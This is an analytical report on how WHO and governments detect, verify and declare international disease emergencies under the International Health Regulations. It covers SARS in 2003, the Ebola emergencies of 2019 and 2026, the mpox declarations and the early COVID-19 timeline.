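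Outbreaks were discovered much faster after the revised Regulations took effect in June 2007. But when Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after other dates, they found the largest improvement around June 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. Governments may have begun preparing when the Assembly adopted the text in May 2005, but SARS and the spread of the internet would explain the timing just as well. The delay before public announcement did not shorten significantly after 2007, which suggests that better detection did not make governments much more forthcoming.

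African data show a similar pattern. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, found that the median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, while the median time from detection to notification rose from 1 day to 4.

The latest figures look better, but they do not show how soon WHO heard of outbreaks. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined 83 outbreaks that African governments reported for 2024. The median time to detect an outbreak was 4 days, and the median time from detection to notifying national health authorities was less than 24 hours. But Marburg virus disease took 18 days to detect, and national authorities heard of one meningitis outbreak 103 days after it was detected.

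The study also defines "detection" broadly. An outbreak counts as detected when its first patient arrives at a health facility, even if the staff don't recognize the disease. By that measure, the clinic in the border town detected its outbreak on 6 March, when it sent the trader home with malaria drugs, rather than on 18 March, when a doctor became suspicious.

### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target, which starts earlier than the legal deadlines. Health services should detect a suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* gives the initial investigation and epidemiological analysis as examples of these actions. WHO has since included the target in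 its general programme of work, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, uses it to track results.

Investigators have to work out the date of emergence afterwards, because nobody knows that an outbreak is starting when it starts. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, which applied the target at a Ugandan border post, gives the usual definition. Emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms if the disease is new to the area, or the day cases rose above the normal level by a preset amount if the disease is always present there. The date may change if investigators find an earlier patient.

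The figures for 2024 from Moussana and colleagues give a rough idea of how African countries would do against the 7-1-7 target. About three-quarters of the outbreaks had a patient at a health facility within 7 days, and 73.5% were reported to the authorities within a day of that. Each figure covers one step, so the share of outbreaks that met both limits may be lower. The study timed the start of the response, while the last part of the target requires seven completed actions, so it cannot show how many countries would meet that part.

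In the border town, 17 days passed between the trader's first symptoms and the doctor's phone call, so the government would have missed the 7-1-7 target while meeting both legal deadlines. That makes 7-1-7 a better measure of how well surveillance works, but states have no legal duty to meet it. The target also covers only notification of the country's own health authorities, so a government could meet all three parts without telling WHO.

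### Scoring core capacities

Core capacities make the earlier stages possible. Besides surveillance, Annex 1 requires laboratory analysis, specialised staff, supplies, an emergency plan, and a direct line to senior officials who can approve control measures quickly, all available around the clock. Designated ports and airports need medical services and somewhere to interview travellers and, if necessary, quarantine them. The 2024 amendments added access to health services and the ability to counter misinformation.

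States grade themselves on these capacities every year in a mandatory report to WHO. They can also volunteer for a joint external evaluation, in which outside experts review the country's own assessment. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* describes how South Sudan used this method in 2017. A team of 25 people from across the government first graded the country on 48 indicators in 19 technical areas, from 1 for no capacity to 5 for sustainable capacity. Self-grading needs few resources and covers nearly every country, but a government may overstate its abilities, or understate them to attract aid. Outside reviewers can challenge the grades, but only in countries that invite them.

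Exercises test whether the arrangements work. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025), in *Exercise Crystal*, analysed 16 simulations that WHO's Western Pacific office ran between 2008 and 2024. On average, organisers reached 99% of participating focal points by e-mail but only 64% by telephone, although the Regulations require focal points to be reachable at all times. On average, 80% notified WHO of the simulated event. In 2024, when the scenario was an outbreak of the insect-borne Oropouche virus, only 20 of the 35 participants did.

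COVID-19 was a much harder test, and high preparedness ratings did not clearly predict which countries would do well. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between these ratings and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly linked to low infection rates. One explanation is that the ratings measure whether a country has laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders will use them or its people will follow advice.

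Another explanation is that countries with good surveillance look worse because they count more of their dead. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, therefore used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths. On this measure, countries that had scored higher on the index, a ranking independent of WHO's two methods, tended to have lower mortality. Neither study tested how quickly a country would notify WHO of a new disease, because almost all of the countries compared were dealing with a virus that had arrived from abroad.

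## SARS and the right to act on unofficial reports

Notification works only if a government is willing to report. In the winter of 2002–2003, China told WHO nothing for almost three months about a new, severe pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The epidemic that followed shaped the articles of the 2005 Regulations that let WHO act on reports from other sources.

### From Foshan to the ninth floor

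The first known case of SARS occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. According to a chronology from the University of Massachusetts, the early cases were scattered and appeared during outbreaks of seasonal influenza, so a doctor who saw only one had little reason to suspect a new disease. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), written during the epidemic, reports that some of the first hints to reach WHO came from the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian computer program that searched news feeds for signs of disease.

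China's Ministry of Health first reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first case. The report listed 305 cases and five deaths, and about 30% of the patients were health workers. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) published the figures the next day. On 14 February, WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) passed on the Chinese authorities' assurance that the outbreak was coming under control.

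A week later Liu Jianlun, a doctor who had treated pneumonia patients in Guangdong, checked into the Metropole hotel in Hong Kong, already sick. He infected at least 12 guests and visitors to the ninth floor by WHO's count, or at least 16 according to *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*, an article in WHO's *Bulletin*. The people he infected started outbreaks in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. The article traces about 4,000 cases and 550 deaths outside China and Taiwan to his stay. Hong Kong's health department had identified the link to the hotel by 19 March, and WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* reported it the next day.

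A businessman who had visited the ninth floor entered a private hospital in Hanoi on 26 February. Carlo Urbani, a WHO epidemiologist based in Vietnam, was asked to help, and on 28 February he warned WHO's regional office about several cases of unusual pneumonia. By 10 March at least 22 of the hospital's staff were ill. Urbani caught SARS and died on 29 March.

### The alerts and the Beijing figures

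WHO issued a global alert on 12 March about a severe pneumonia of unknown cause that seemed to put health workers at high risk. In the early hours of 15 March, Singapore told WHO that a doctor who had treated such patients was flying home from New York with symptoms. WHO identified the flight, and German authorities isolated him when the plane stopped in Frankfurt. Later that morning WHO issued a rare emergency travel advisory. By then it had received reports of more than 150 cases and had named the disease SARS.

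On 2 April WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and on 23 April it extended the advice to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. WHO called these the toughest travel advisories in its 55-year history. It also credited the March alert with success, because every country that imported cases afterwards stopped further transmission or kept it very low, except in some Chinese provinces. WHO was judging its own work, but many hospital staff abroad also said the alert had helped them recognise cases quickly.

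In late March China raised its count of Guangdong cases through the end of February from 305 to 792, and its count of deaths from five to 31. WHO's experts did not get permission to visit the province until 2 April. Beijing was reporting very few cases, but that month *Time* magazine obtained a letter in which Jiang Yanyong, a physician at an army hospital there, alleged that the true number was much higher. On 15 April a WHO team received permission to visit Beijing's military hospitals. The next day it estimated that the city might have as many as 200 cases, against an official figure of 37. On 20 April the Chinese authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases.

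Vietnam, which had reported promptly and asked for help, became the first country to contain its outbreak, on 28 April. In all, SARS infected 8,096 people in about 30 countries and territories and killed 774.

### A gap in the rules

Neither China's silence about SARS nor the low figures from Beijing broke any duty to notify under the IHR. The 1969 regulations were still in force, and they required notification of only three diseases. SARS was not one of them, so a government could have obeyed every article without ever reporting it.

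In 2003 no rule in the IHR required governments to report SARS, so concealing cases was not a breach, and stronger enforcement would not have produced an earlier report. In its May 2003 account, WHO accordingly criticised concealment as a mistake rather than a violation, warning that a government that hides cases loses credibility, harms its economy and its neighbours, and may let the outbreak grow out of control.

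The same silence would probably be a breach under the present text. An unexplained pneumonia that infected many health workers would have met the test for notification even before the disease had a name. But if provincial officials had kept the outbreak from Beijing in December 2002, the central government could have met its deadlines and still reported late. COVID-19 exposed the separate problem of a government that is slow even when the duties exist.

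### What WHO can do with a rumour

WHO had used unofficial reports for years before the 2005 text mentioned them, and had been using GPHIN since 1997. The 2005 text requires governments to answer when WHO asks about such reports.

Article 9(1) allows WHO to consider reports from sources other than the affected state's own notifications and consultations, such as a newspaper, a doctor or an aid agency. WHO must assess these reports by established epidemiological principles. Before acting on a report, it must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to obtain verification.

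When WHO requests verification under Article 10, it must tell the government which reports it is trying to verify. The government's first reply is due within 24 hours and can simply acknowledge the request, but within the same 24 hours the government must also supply any public health information it has on the event, such as case numbers.

If Jiang's letter reached WHO today, WHO could therefore put its claims to the Chinese government and expect an answer the next day. But Jiang might have reason to worry that WHO would disclose his name. Article 9(1) requires WHO to make the information it receives available to states, and lets it keep a source confidential "only where it is duly justified". After his letter became public, the Chinese authorities began to monitor him. His case would seem to justify confidentiality, but the article makes disclosure the default, which could deter informants.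 The same default for AI incidents could deter reports from employees or outside victims who notice an incident first.

Under Article 10(4) of the 2005 Regulations, if a government declines WHO's offer to help assess an event, WHO "may" share the available information with other states when the size of the risk justifies it. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should". They also changed the timing of the offer from "when" WHO receives information about a possible emergency to "upon receiving" it, which suggests more urgency. They did not change Article 9.

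The change to "should" makes it harder for WHO to defend staying silent, but "should" is weaker than the "shall" that the Regulations use for firm duties. WHO must still take the affected state's views into account. The provision also applies only when a state does not accept the offer. A government that accepts and then spends weeks discussing visas has arguably not refused, even though its neighbours learn no more than they would have after a refusal.

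Article 11 also requires WHO to send all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. The article limits what WHO may pass on from a state's own notifications and consultations and from reports about risks abroad, but not from a report that WHO found in a newspaper. A government that notifies early therefore has more control over the information than one that waits for WHO to ask, which gives governments a modest incentive to notify. In either case, WHO must consult the affected state before sharing the information but does not need its consent.

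### Nine million items a month

ProMED, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, is an online forum where health specialists share reports of outbreaks. It carried an early alert about the Wuhan pneumonia in December 2019. In 2003 GPHIN, which Health Canada developed with WHO, automatically scanned over 950 news feeds and discussion groups for key words and picked up more than 18,000 items a day. Software and human reviewers reduced these to about 200 that deserved further analysis by WHO. By 2006 GPHIN worked in seven languages, according to *International Epidemic Intelligence at the Institut de Veille Sanitaire, France*.

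SARS led WHO's Western Pacific office to start its own daily search for rumours in 2004. *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region* reports that one trainee epidemiologist, funded by the Japanese government, did this work at first.

WHO's main tool is now Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which gathers material from news sites, social media, government pages and expert groups. Its language-processing software helps analysts find relevant reports. EIOS also draws on older systems such as GPHIN and ProMED. WHO (2025) announced an upgraded version in October and offers the system free to member states.

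Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, explain the work with an invented example. An analyst finds an article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province. She suspects cholera, compares the article with other reports and past figures, and finds that cholera is rare there and the death rate is unusually high. After talking to WHO's cholera specialists, she passes the report through the regional office to WHO's office in the country, which confirms it with the health ministry the next day. The government then notifies WHO as well. WHO has staff in 147 countries, territories and areas, so it can often check a rumour with people nearby before it sends a formal request.

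Only a tiny fraction of what WHO scans becomes a verified event. WHO slides from 2025 give the monthly flow as 9 million pieces of information, 60,000 signals scanned, about 1,000 relevant signals and 35 newly verified events. In one week of June 2026, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026), teams screened about 666,000 raw signals, selected 36 for closer assessment and verified four new events. WHO evidently counts "signals" differently in the two documents.

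### How often someone else reports first

In 2003 WHO estimated that GPHIN supplied the first hints of about 40% of the 200 to 250 outbreaks WHO verified each year. Later figures do not count media reports separately. WHO (2022) sorts the first sources of confirmed events into two groups, governments and everyone else, including WHO itself. The 2022 figure in the table covers all newly recorded events and comes from BusinessDay's *Africa, Americas account for half of new disease reports to WHO*, a press account of a later WHO report.

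| Events | Share first reported by the focal point or national government |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2001–2020 | 34% |
| Worldwide, yearly average for 2007–2020 | 43% |
| Worldwide, 2022 | 55% |
| African Region, 2020 | 19% |
| Region of the Americas, 2020 | 74% |
| European Region, 2020 | 82% |

WHO first heard of roughly half of events from somewhere other than the government's official channels, but that share overstates the role of rumours. In Africa, WHO's country offices pass messages between focal points and the regional office, so some of the events credited to WHO probably began with a call from a health ministry. In a set of 415 outbreaks in the African Region, media monitoring contributed to the first detection of about a quarter.

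The share of events first reported by outside sources can fall even when open-source detection is working. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, found that in countries using EIOS, the share of events first detected and reported by the government rose from 68% to 85% in the year after training. Officials who read the same news as WHO can report an event first. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in those years may explain some of the rise.

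Governments often miss the 24-hour deadline for answering WHO's requests. WHO (2020) reported that 39% of replies in the Americas and 67% in Europe arrived on time in 2018. In 2020 the shares rose to 62% and 88%, though these figures are based on only 42 and 17 requests. WHO attributes the rise partly to the urgency of COVID-19. Of the 351 requests WHO sent worldwide in 2022, 66% received an answer within 48 hours and 11% received none.

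### False alarms and uneven scrutiny

Of the 7,321 events that WHO recorded from 2001 to 2020, 22% either were not outbreaks or posed no international risk. In the Americas the share was 41%. WHO says the African Region does not record all of its false alarms, so the true worldwide share is higher. Another 5% of the events worldwide could not be verified because the authorities gave no information.

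Each false alarm takes up officials' time, and a small health ministry may have few people to spare. Damage to trade or tourism is easier to contain, because WHO asks its questions privately. A quick check may help the country if the rumour is already in the newspapers, since WHO can then publicly refute it.

The scrutiny also falls unevenly. A system that scans newspapers and websites will find more in a country where journalists and doctors speak freely than in one where they are afraid to. WHO warns that the absence of a listed signal does not mean that nothing is happening. An open country may therefore have to answer more questions, and its honest reports may bring penalties that a secretive country escapes for a while. Canada told WHO on 14 March 2003 what it was doing about the cases in Toronto, and on 23 April WHO advised travellers to stay away from the city. It withdrew the advice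 a week later. China's concealment delayed similar advice against travel there but did not prevent it.

It is hard to tell how often WHO keeps quiet because a government objects, since there is no public record of the warnings it never issues. WHO has good reasons to avoid a quarrel, because it needs the government's permission to send experts and will get most of its later information from the government. Even so, in 2003 it advised against travel to Guangdong and Beijing while it still needed China's cooperation, and when no article in the IHR addressed unofficial reports.

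WHO has not always been quick to use its power to speak. Hamblion and colleagues, most of whom work for WHO, acknowledge that it was late in detecting and communicating the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, years after the new articles took effect. They do not attribute the delay to government objections. In *Embedding public health intelligence into the global public health architecture*, Saad Duque, Greene-Cramer and colleagues (2024), also writing from inside WHO, call verification one of the steps that limit its speed, especially in remote or war-torn areas. When verification is slow, they write, WHO weighs speed against accuracy in sharing information, and it can ask other organisations to help confirm a report.

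Much of what WHO shares stays on its secure website for focal points. In 2023 it recorded 365 events and published 68 outbreak notices. Many of the other events were probably too minor or local to need a notice, but the public has no way to check.

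## Declaring an international emergency

WHO verifies around 35 new events in a typical month, and very few lead it to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Its Directors-General have declared nine since the Regulations took effect in 2007.

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force |
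| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
| Zika and linked neurological disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox, many countries | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, mainly in Africa | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 May 2026 | Still in force |

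Up to 2023, Emergency Committees also considered three events that never became PHEICs: Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever in 2016, and an Ebola outbreak in the Congolese province of Équateur in 2018.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 1 sets three conditions for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event must be "extraordinary", pose "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease", and "potentially require a coordinated international response". The Regulations set no numerical thresholds and do not define "extraordinary", so the meaning has to come from practice. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read 66 committee statements on nine events, from H1N1 to the first weeks of COVID-19, and noted which conditions each statement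 relied on.

Committees have called events extraordinary for different reasons. With H1N1 and Zika, one reason was how little anyone knew about the virus. Polio, an old and well-understood disease, qualified because the world was close to eradicating it and had begun to lose ground. The MERS committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never called the event extraordinary, although the virus was as new as any of the others.

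The condition on international spread requires only a risk, so a disease still confined to one country can meet it. Committees have sometimes accepted a risk alone and sometimes looked for cases abroad. In its first statement, the Zika committee recommended a PHEIC without mentioning international spread, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. The yellow fever committee acknowledged a risk to other states and a need for more international support, but still recommended against a PHEIC. The polio committee counted the Hajj, the yearly pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to extend its emergency, but the MERS committee did not, even though most MERS cases were in Saudi Arabia.

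Because of the word "potentially", an event meets the last condition if it might need coordination between countries. Several committees read it that way. But the committee on the Équateur outbreak reasoned that the existing response was already "rapid and comprehensive", which makes the condition depend on whether the response needs improving. On that reading, a country that handles a dangerous outbreak well is less likely to get a declaration.

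Mullen and colleagues conclude that committees applied the conditions inconsistently and often failed to say which ones an event had met. They looked only at the official statements, and a vague statement can follow a careful discussion. But other governments see only the statement, so a vague one is a problem even when the discussion was careful. Mullen and colleagues recommend that committees present the evidence for each of the three conditions in every statement, and that they include experts in global health law, which no committee had.

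A later study, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements, up to November 2023. It found the same inconsistency but better explanations. Statements averaged 1,020 words before COVID-19 and 2,992 afterwards. The mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three conditions in substance, but it did not revisit them when that emergency ended in 2023.

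The two studies disagree about whether the committee considered H1N1 extraordinary when it recommended the declaration. Mullen and colleagues report that it did, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this. Some early statements were only a couple of hundred words long, so anyone classifying them has to guess what the committee meant.

### Who decides under Article 12

The Director-General has to consider five things: what the affected state has reported, the decision instrument, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. The affected state cannot veto a declaration, but it can later propose that the Director-General end the emergency and can put its case to the committee.

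If the Director-General and the affected state agree that the event is a PHEIC, Article 12 requires the Director-General to ask the committee about suitable temporary recommendations. If they have not agreed after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC. In practice, committees before 2026 advised on both questions whether or not there was a disagreement.

Directors-General have usually followed the committee's view. In 2022, however, the mpox committee was divided and first advised against a declaration. When the committee met again a month later, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus decided the three conditions were met and declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). According to the study of 101 statements, no Director-General had previously overruled a committee on whether to declare one.

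### What a declaration changes

The main legal effect of a declaration is that the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations under Article 15, for three months at a time. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) points out that nobody is responsible for checking whether states follow them. WHO's annual report on the Regulations breaks its figures down by region at most, so readers cannot tell which governments ignored the advice. The recommendations do have some indirect legal weight, because a state that goes further than WHO advised must justify itself under Article 43.

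A declaration gives WHO no right to enter a country and no power over vaccine manufacturers, and the Regulations attach no funding to it. The 2024 amendments require WHO to help states obtain health products during a PHEIC, but *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) argues that WHO has limited authority to do this effectively.

Much of a declaration's practical value comes from the attention it draws. Jee, a member of the committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of the declaration was to alarm countries with weak health systems so that they would prepare quickly. It also gave WHO a framework for supporting them, and four days later WHO proposed a response plan. But attention can also harm the affected country, since other governments may respond with travel and trade restrictions. Opinio Juris' *The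 Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) notes that temporary recommendations are partly meant to counteract unnecessary restrictions, and that states have disregarded these recommendations in past emergencies.

### Eleven months in eastern Congo

During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Congolese provinces of North Kivu and Ituri in 2018, the committee weighed the effects of declaring an emergency as well as whether the outbreak met the definition of one. It met three times without recommending a PHEIC. At the first two meetings it judged the risk of national and regional spread to be high, but thought the virus was unlikely to spread beyond the bordering countries. The definition refers to a risk to "other States" and does not exclude neighbours.

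By the third meeting, on 14 June 2019, people had fallen ill in Uganda. The committee acknowledged that this was international spread, called the outbreak extraordinary, and asked the international community to "step up funding and support". It then concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three conditions, though it is hard to see which one was missing.

The better explanation is that members doubted a declaration would help. They discussed its possible unintended consequences at length, and in one statement before July the committee said that formal temporary recommendations would not improve the response. This concern was serious, because a border closure can keep out medical staff and supplies as well as patients. Article 12 partly supports it, since the Director-General must assess interference with traffic, among other things. But this concern is a reason to withhold a declaration,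 and the committee presented it as a finding that the definition was not met.

On 17 July, more than 11 months into the outbreak, the committee changed its advice. Its main stated reason was a first case in Goma, a transport hub of two million people. Because Goma is in Congo, this was weaker evidence of international spread than the cases in Uganda a month earlier. Members also felt that the world was paying too little attention and hoped that a PHEIC would make it "take notice". Lack of attention is not one of the conditions for a PHEIC either.

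Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, if any. In West Africa, WHO published the official notification of Ebola in March 2014 but did not convene a committee until August. Critics of that delay had a stronger case than critics of the delay in eastern Congo, because the virus had already reached several countries and the response was far too small. In eastern Congo, a large response was under way before the declaration.

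### The Bundibugyo emergency of 2026

Seven years later WHO moved much faster. The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola on 15 May 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is one of the rarer viruses that produce the disease and had no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May Tedros determined that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and the Emergency Committee first met on 19 May.

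This order of steps had not been used before. In 2009 the committee met and the Director-General declared the H1N1 emergency later the same day, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. The committee also met before each of the next five declarations, according to the chronology in Mullen and colleagues. Both mpox declarations followed committee meetings too.

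Article 12 seems to let the Director-General declare an emergency before the committee meets if the affected state agrees, because the committee then only has to advise on recommendations. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider in making the determination, so a stricter reading could require that advice first. The gain from declaring early was modest. The declaration came two days before the committee met, but the first temporary recommendations still had to wait until 22 May.

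It was also the first PHEIC declared since the 2024 amendments took effect, so Tedros had to decide whether it was a pandemic emergency too, and he found that it was not.

Uganda stopped its part of the outbreak quickly. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports no new cases after 16 July. In Congo the epidemic kept growing. By the committee's second meeting on 18 August, there were over 5,000 confirmed cases and 2,325 deaths (Bir and Taştan Sevinç, 2026), already more deaths than in the whole 2018–2020 epidemic. The committee called the growth and geographic spread a matter of "grave concern", and Tedros kept the PHEIC in place.

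The recommendations that followed are a good example of what temporary recommendations contain. WHO (2026) grouped states by the risk they faced and put Congo, the only country with community transmission, in a group of its own. It advised the government to:

- report suspected, probable and confirmed cases to WHO every day
- investigate each alert within 24 hours and follow each contact of a patient for 21 days
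- negotiate security corridors so that health workers could reach affected communities
- speed up customs clearance for medical supplies and pay health workers on time
- investigate every death outside a treatment centre, partly to learn why people were refusing safe burials

Each item is labelled as new, modified or extended from May. The advice is detailed, but much of it depends on things a declaration cannot provide, such as money for salaries and the willingness of armed groups to let ambulances through.

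By the third meeting, on 17 November, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, with active transmission in 48 health zones. Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 had happened outside treatment centres, which means health workers were finding many patients too late or not at all. Axadle's *DRC’s Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains its response* reports that children made up over a quarter of confirmed infections and a third of deaths, and that cases and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic.

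Tedros extended the PHEIC on 18 November and issued new recommendations a week later. They call for more intensive work wherever cases are increasing and for targeted measures in other countries to identify travellers who may have been exposed. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that the committee wanted faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments and warned about infections from unsafe injections in clinics. On 30 November, health workers reportedly began giving an experimental vaccine to patients' contacts and to the contacts of those contacts.

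DR Congo had 12,484 confirmed Ebola cases and 6,162 deaths as of 1 December, according to the latest official count in WAM's *Ebola death toll reaches 6,162 in DR Congo, cases exceed 12,000* (2026). Cases had risen by over 400 a week since 17 November. Kenya had recorded nine imported cases and two deaths, and France and Nigeria had isolated cases, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). WHO reported in November that Kenya and Nigeria had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring their outbreaks over.

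WHO took two days to declare an international emergency in 2026, compared with 11 months in 2018–2019, yet the 2026 epidemic has killed more than twice as many people. This suggests that the speed of a declaration does not decide the outcome, although the comparison is imperfect because the earlier response had an effective vaccine and the 2026 response began without one. Both epidemics took place during armed conflict. A mob attacked a health centre in Beni on 29 November after staff from an Ebola treatment centre had visited, and fighting in Ituri kept health teams out of some communities.

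### One alarm or several

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is either declared or not. The COVID-19 Emergency Committee criticized this "restrictive and binary nature" in January 2020, and WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said publicly that the Regulations should allow intermediate levels. Several states, including the United States, then proposed a graded system.

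Draft amendments to the Regulations from April 2024 added an "early action alert" below the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and a higher level, the pandemic emergency, within it, as Ravelo reported in *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (2024). States rejected the early action alert and kept the pandemic emergency.

The amended Article 1, printed in the Council of the EU's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, defines a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

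1. It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold. The April draft had included political disruption and a test of whether spread across WHO regions was "likely", but both were dropped. The Bundibugyo epidemic probably does not meet the first condition. It has overwhelmed clinics in eastern Congo, but by August no other country had community transmission, and the cases exported since then have led to few further infections.

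Lawrence Gostin, the Georgetown health law professor, told Ravelo that a pandemic emergency comes when "it's really almost too late to do anything about it". He would have preferred a series of alerts, starting with a warning about a potential PHEIC and rising to a PHEIC with pandemic potential. His objection is a little too strong, since the Director-General can act on a "high risk" before the damage is done. But someone has to show a high risk of overloaded hospitals and economic disruption in several countries at once, and that evidence rarely exists in the first weeks.

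The Congolese outbreak of 2018–2019 is probably the best argument for a lower level of alert. In June 2019 the committee wanted to tell the world that the outbreak was extraordinary and underfunded without calling it a PHEIC. It had no formal way to do so, and saying that the outbreak was not a PHEIC was bound to sound reassuring.

An IHR review committee, however, warned that an intermediate level of alarm would not stop governments from ignoring WHO's advice. A lower alarm might also prompt earlier travel restrictions on a country over an outbreak that would have faded by itself. A second threshold also gives committees more to argue about, when they have not applied the first one consistently.

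WHO already has some ways to grade its warnings. It publishes risk ratings, and in the Bundibugyo emergency it gave different advice to states at different levels of risk. It can also issue standing recommendations on a continuing health risk, which, on Nannini and Burci's reading, do not require a PHEIC. WHO first issued them in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox, after those emergencies had ended. They would work poorly as an early warning because the Director-General must first convene a Review Committee and must also submit the recommendations to the World Health Assembly.

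### Africa CDC's declaration

In 2022, African governments gave the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, the power to declare a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. It first did so on 13 August 2024, for mpox. WHO declared a PHEIC over the same outbreak the next day.

Supporters see this as a correction to a system that reacted slowly when Africans were dying. *From PHEIC to PHECs* defends it as a way to reclaim African agency, and cites criticism of how WHO chooses its committees and how they apply the criteria. The African declaration may have added pressure on WHO, but WHO had almost certainly called its committee meeting by then. The committee met the next day, and even the fast-moving committee of 2009 took up to 48 hours to assemble.

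Africa CDC has a weaker legal basis for declaring an emergency than WHO does. Its statute does not define a continental emergency or set criteria for one, so the experts who advised on mpox wrote their own. Their criteria covered nine areas, including the severity of the disease, its spread, the supply of health products, and public fear. Another group could write different criteria for the next outbreak. The agency also lacks the money to send vaccines and staff across the continent by itself.

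WHO and Africa CDC could also disagree about whether to declare an emergency. They did not disagree over mpox, and by September 2024 they had agreed on a joint plan with a single budget. A continental declaration would be most useful in a case like June 2019, when WHO's committee saw grave danger to Congo's neighbours but little to other countries. In such a case, however, Africa CDC could declare an emergency while WHO did not, and governments outside Africa would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

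## COVID-19 and the failure of duties that existed

In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan admitted patients with a pneumonia that nobody could identify, as hospitals in Guangdong had done seventeen years earlier. This time the IHR covered the disease before it had a name. China had a legal duty to assess the outbreak, report it and answer WHO's questions. It nearly met the deadlines but did worse in what it told WHO over the following three weeks.

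### December 2019 to March 2020

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) is the main report of a review that the World Health Assembly requested in May 2020. Former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the Panel, which interviewed people in China and read WHO's internal correspondence. The table combines the Panel's chronology with WHO's published timeline (2020) and Lawrence's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), written for the US Congress. The entry for 27 December comes from a Chinese government white paper, as summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*.

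| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December – 2 January | Wuhan hospitals admit 41 patients who later test positive for the virus |
| 24 December | Doctors send a sample from a patient who is not responding to treatment to a private laboratory |
| 27 December | A hospital reports several unexplained pneumonias to a district disease control centre |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online |
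| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases; WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1 January | WHO asks China for information |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus; WHO repeats its request |
| 3 January | WHO requests verification under Article 10; Chinese officials brief it on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments; a Shanghai laboratory's full genome goes to a public database, which does not yet release it |
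| 9 January | WHO reports that China has identified a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | A Chinese research team publishes the genome; China shares it with WHO |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people and has infected health workers |
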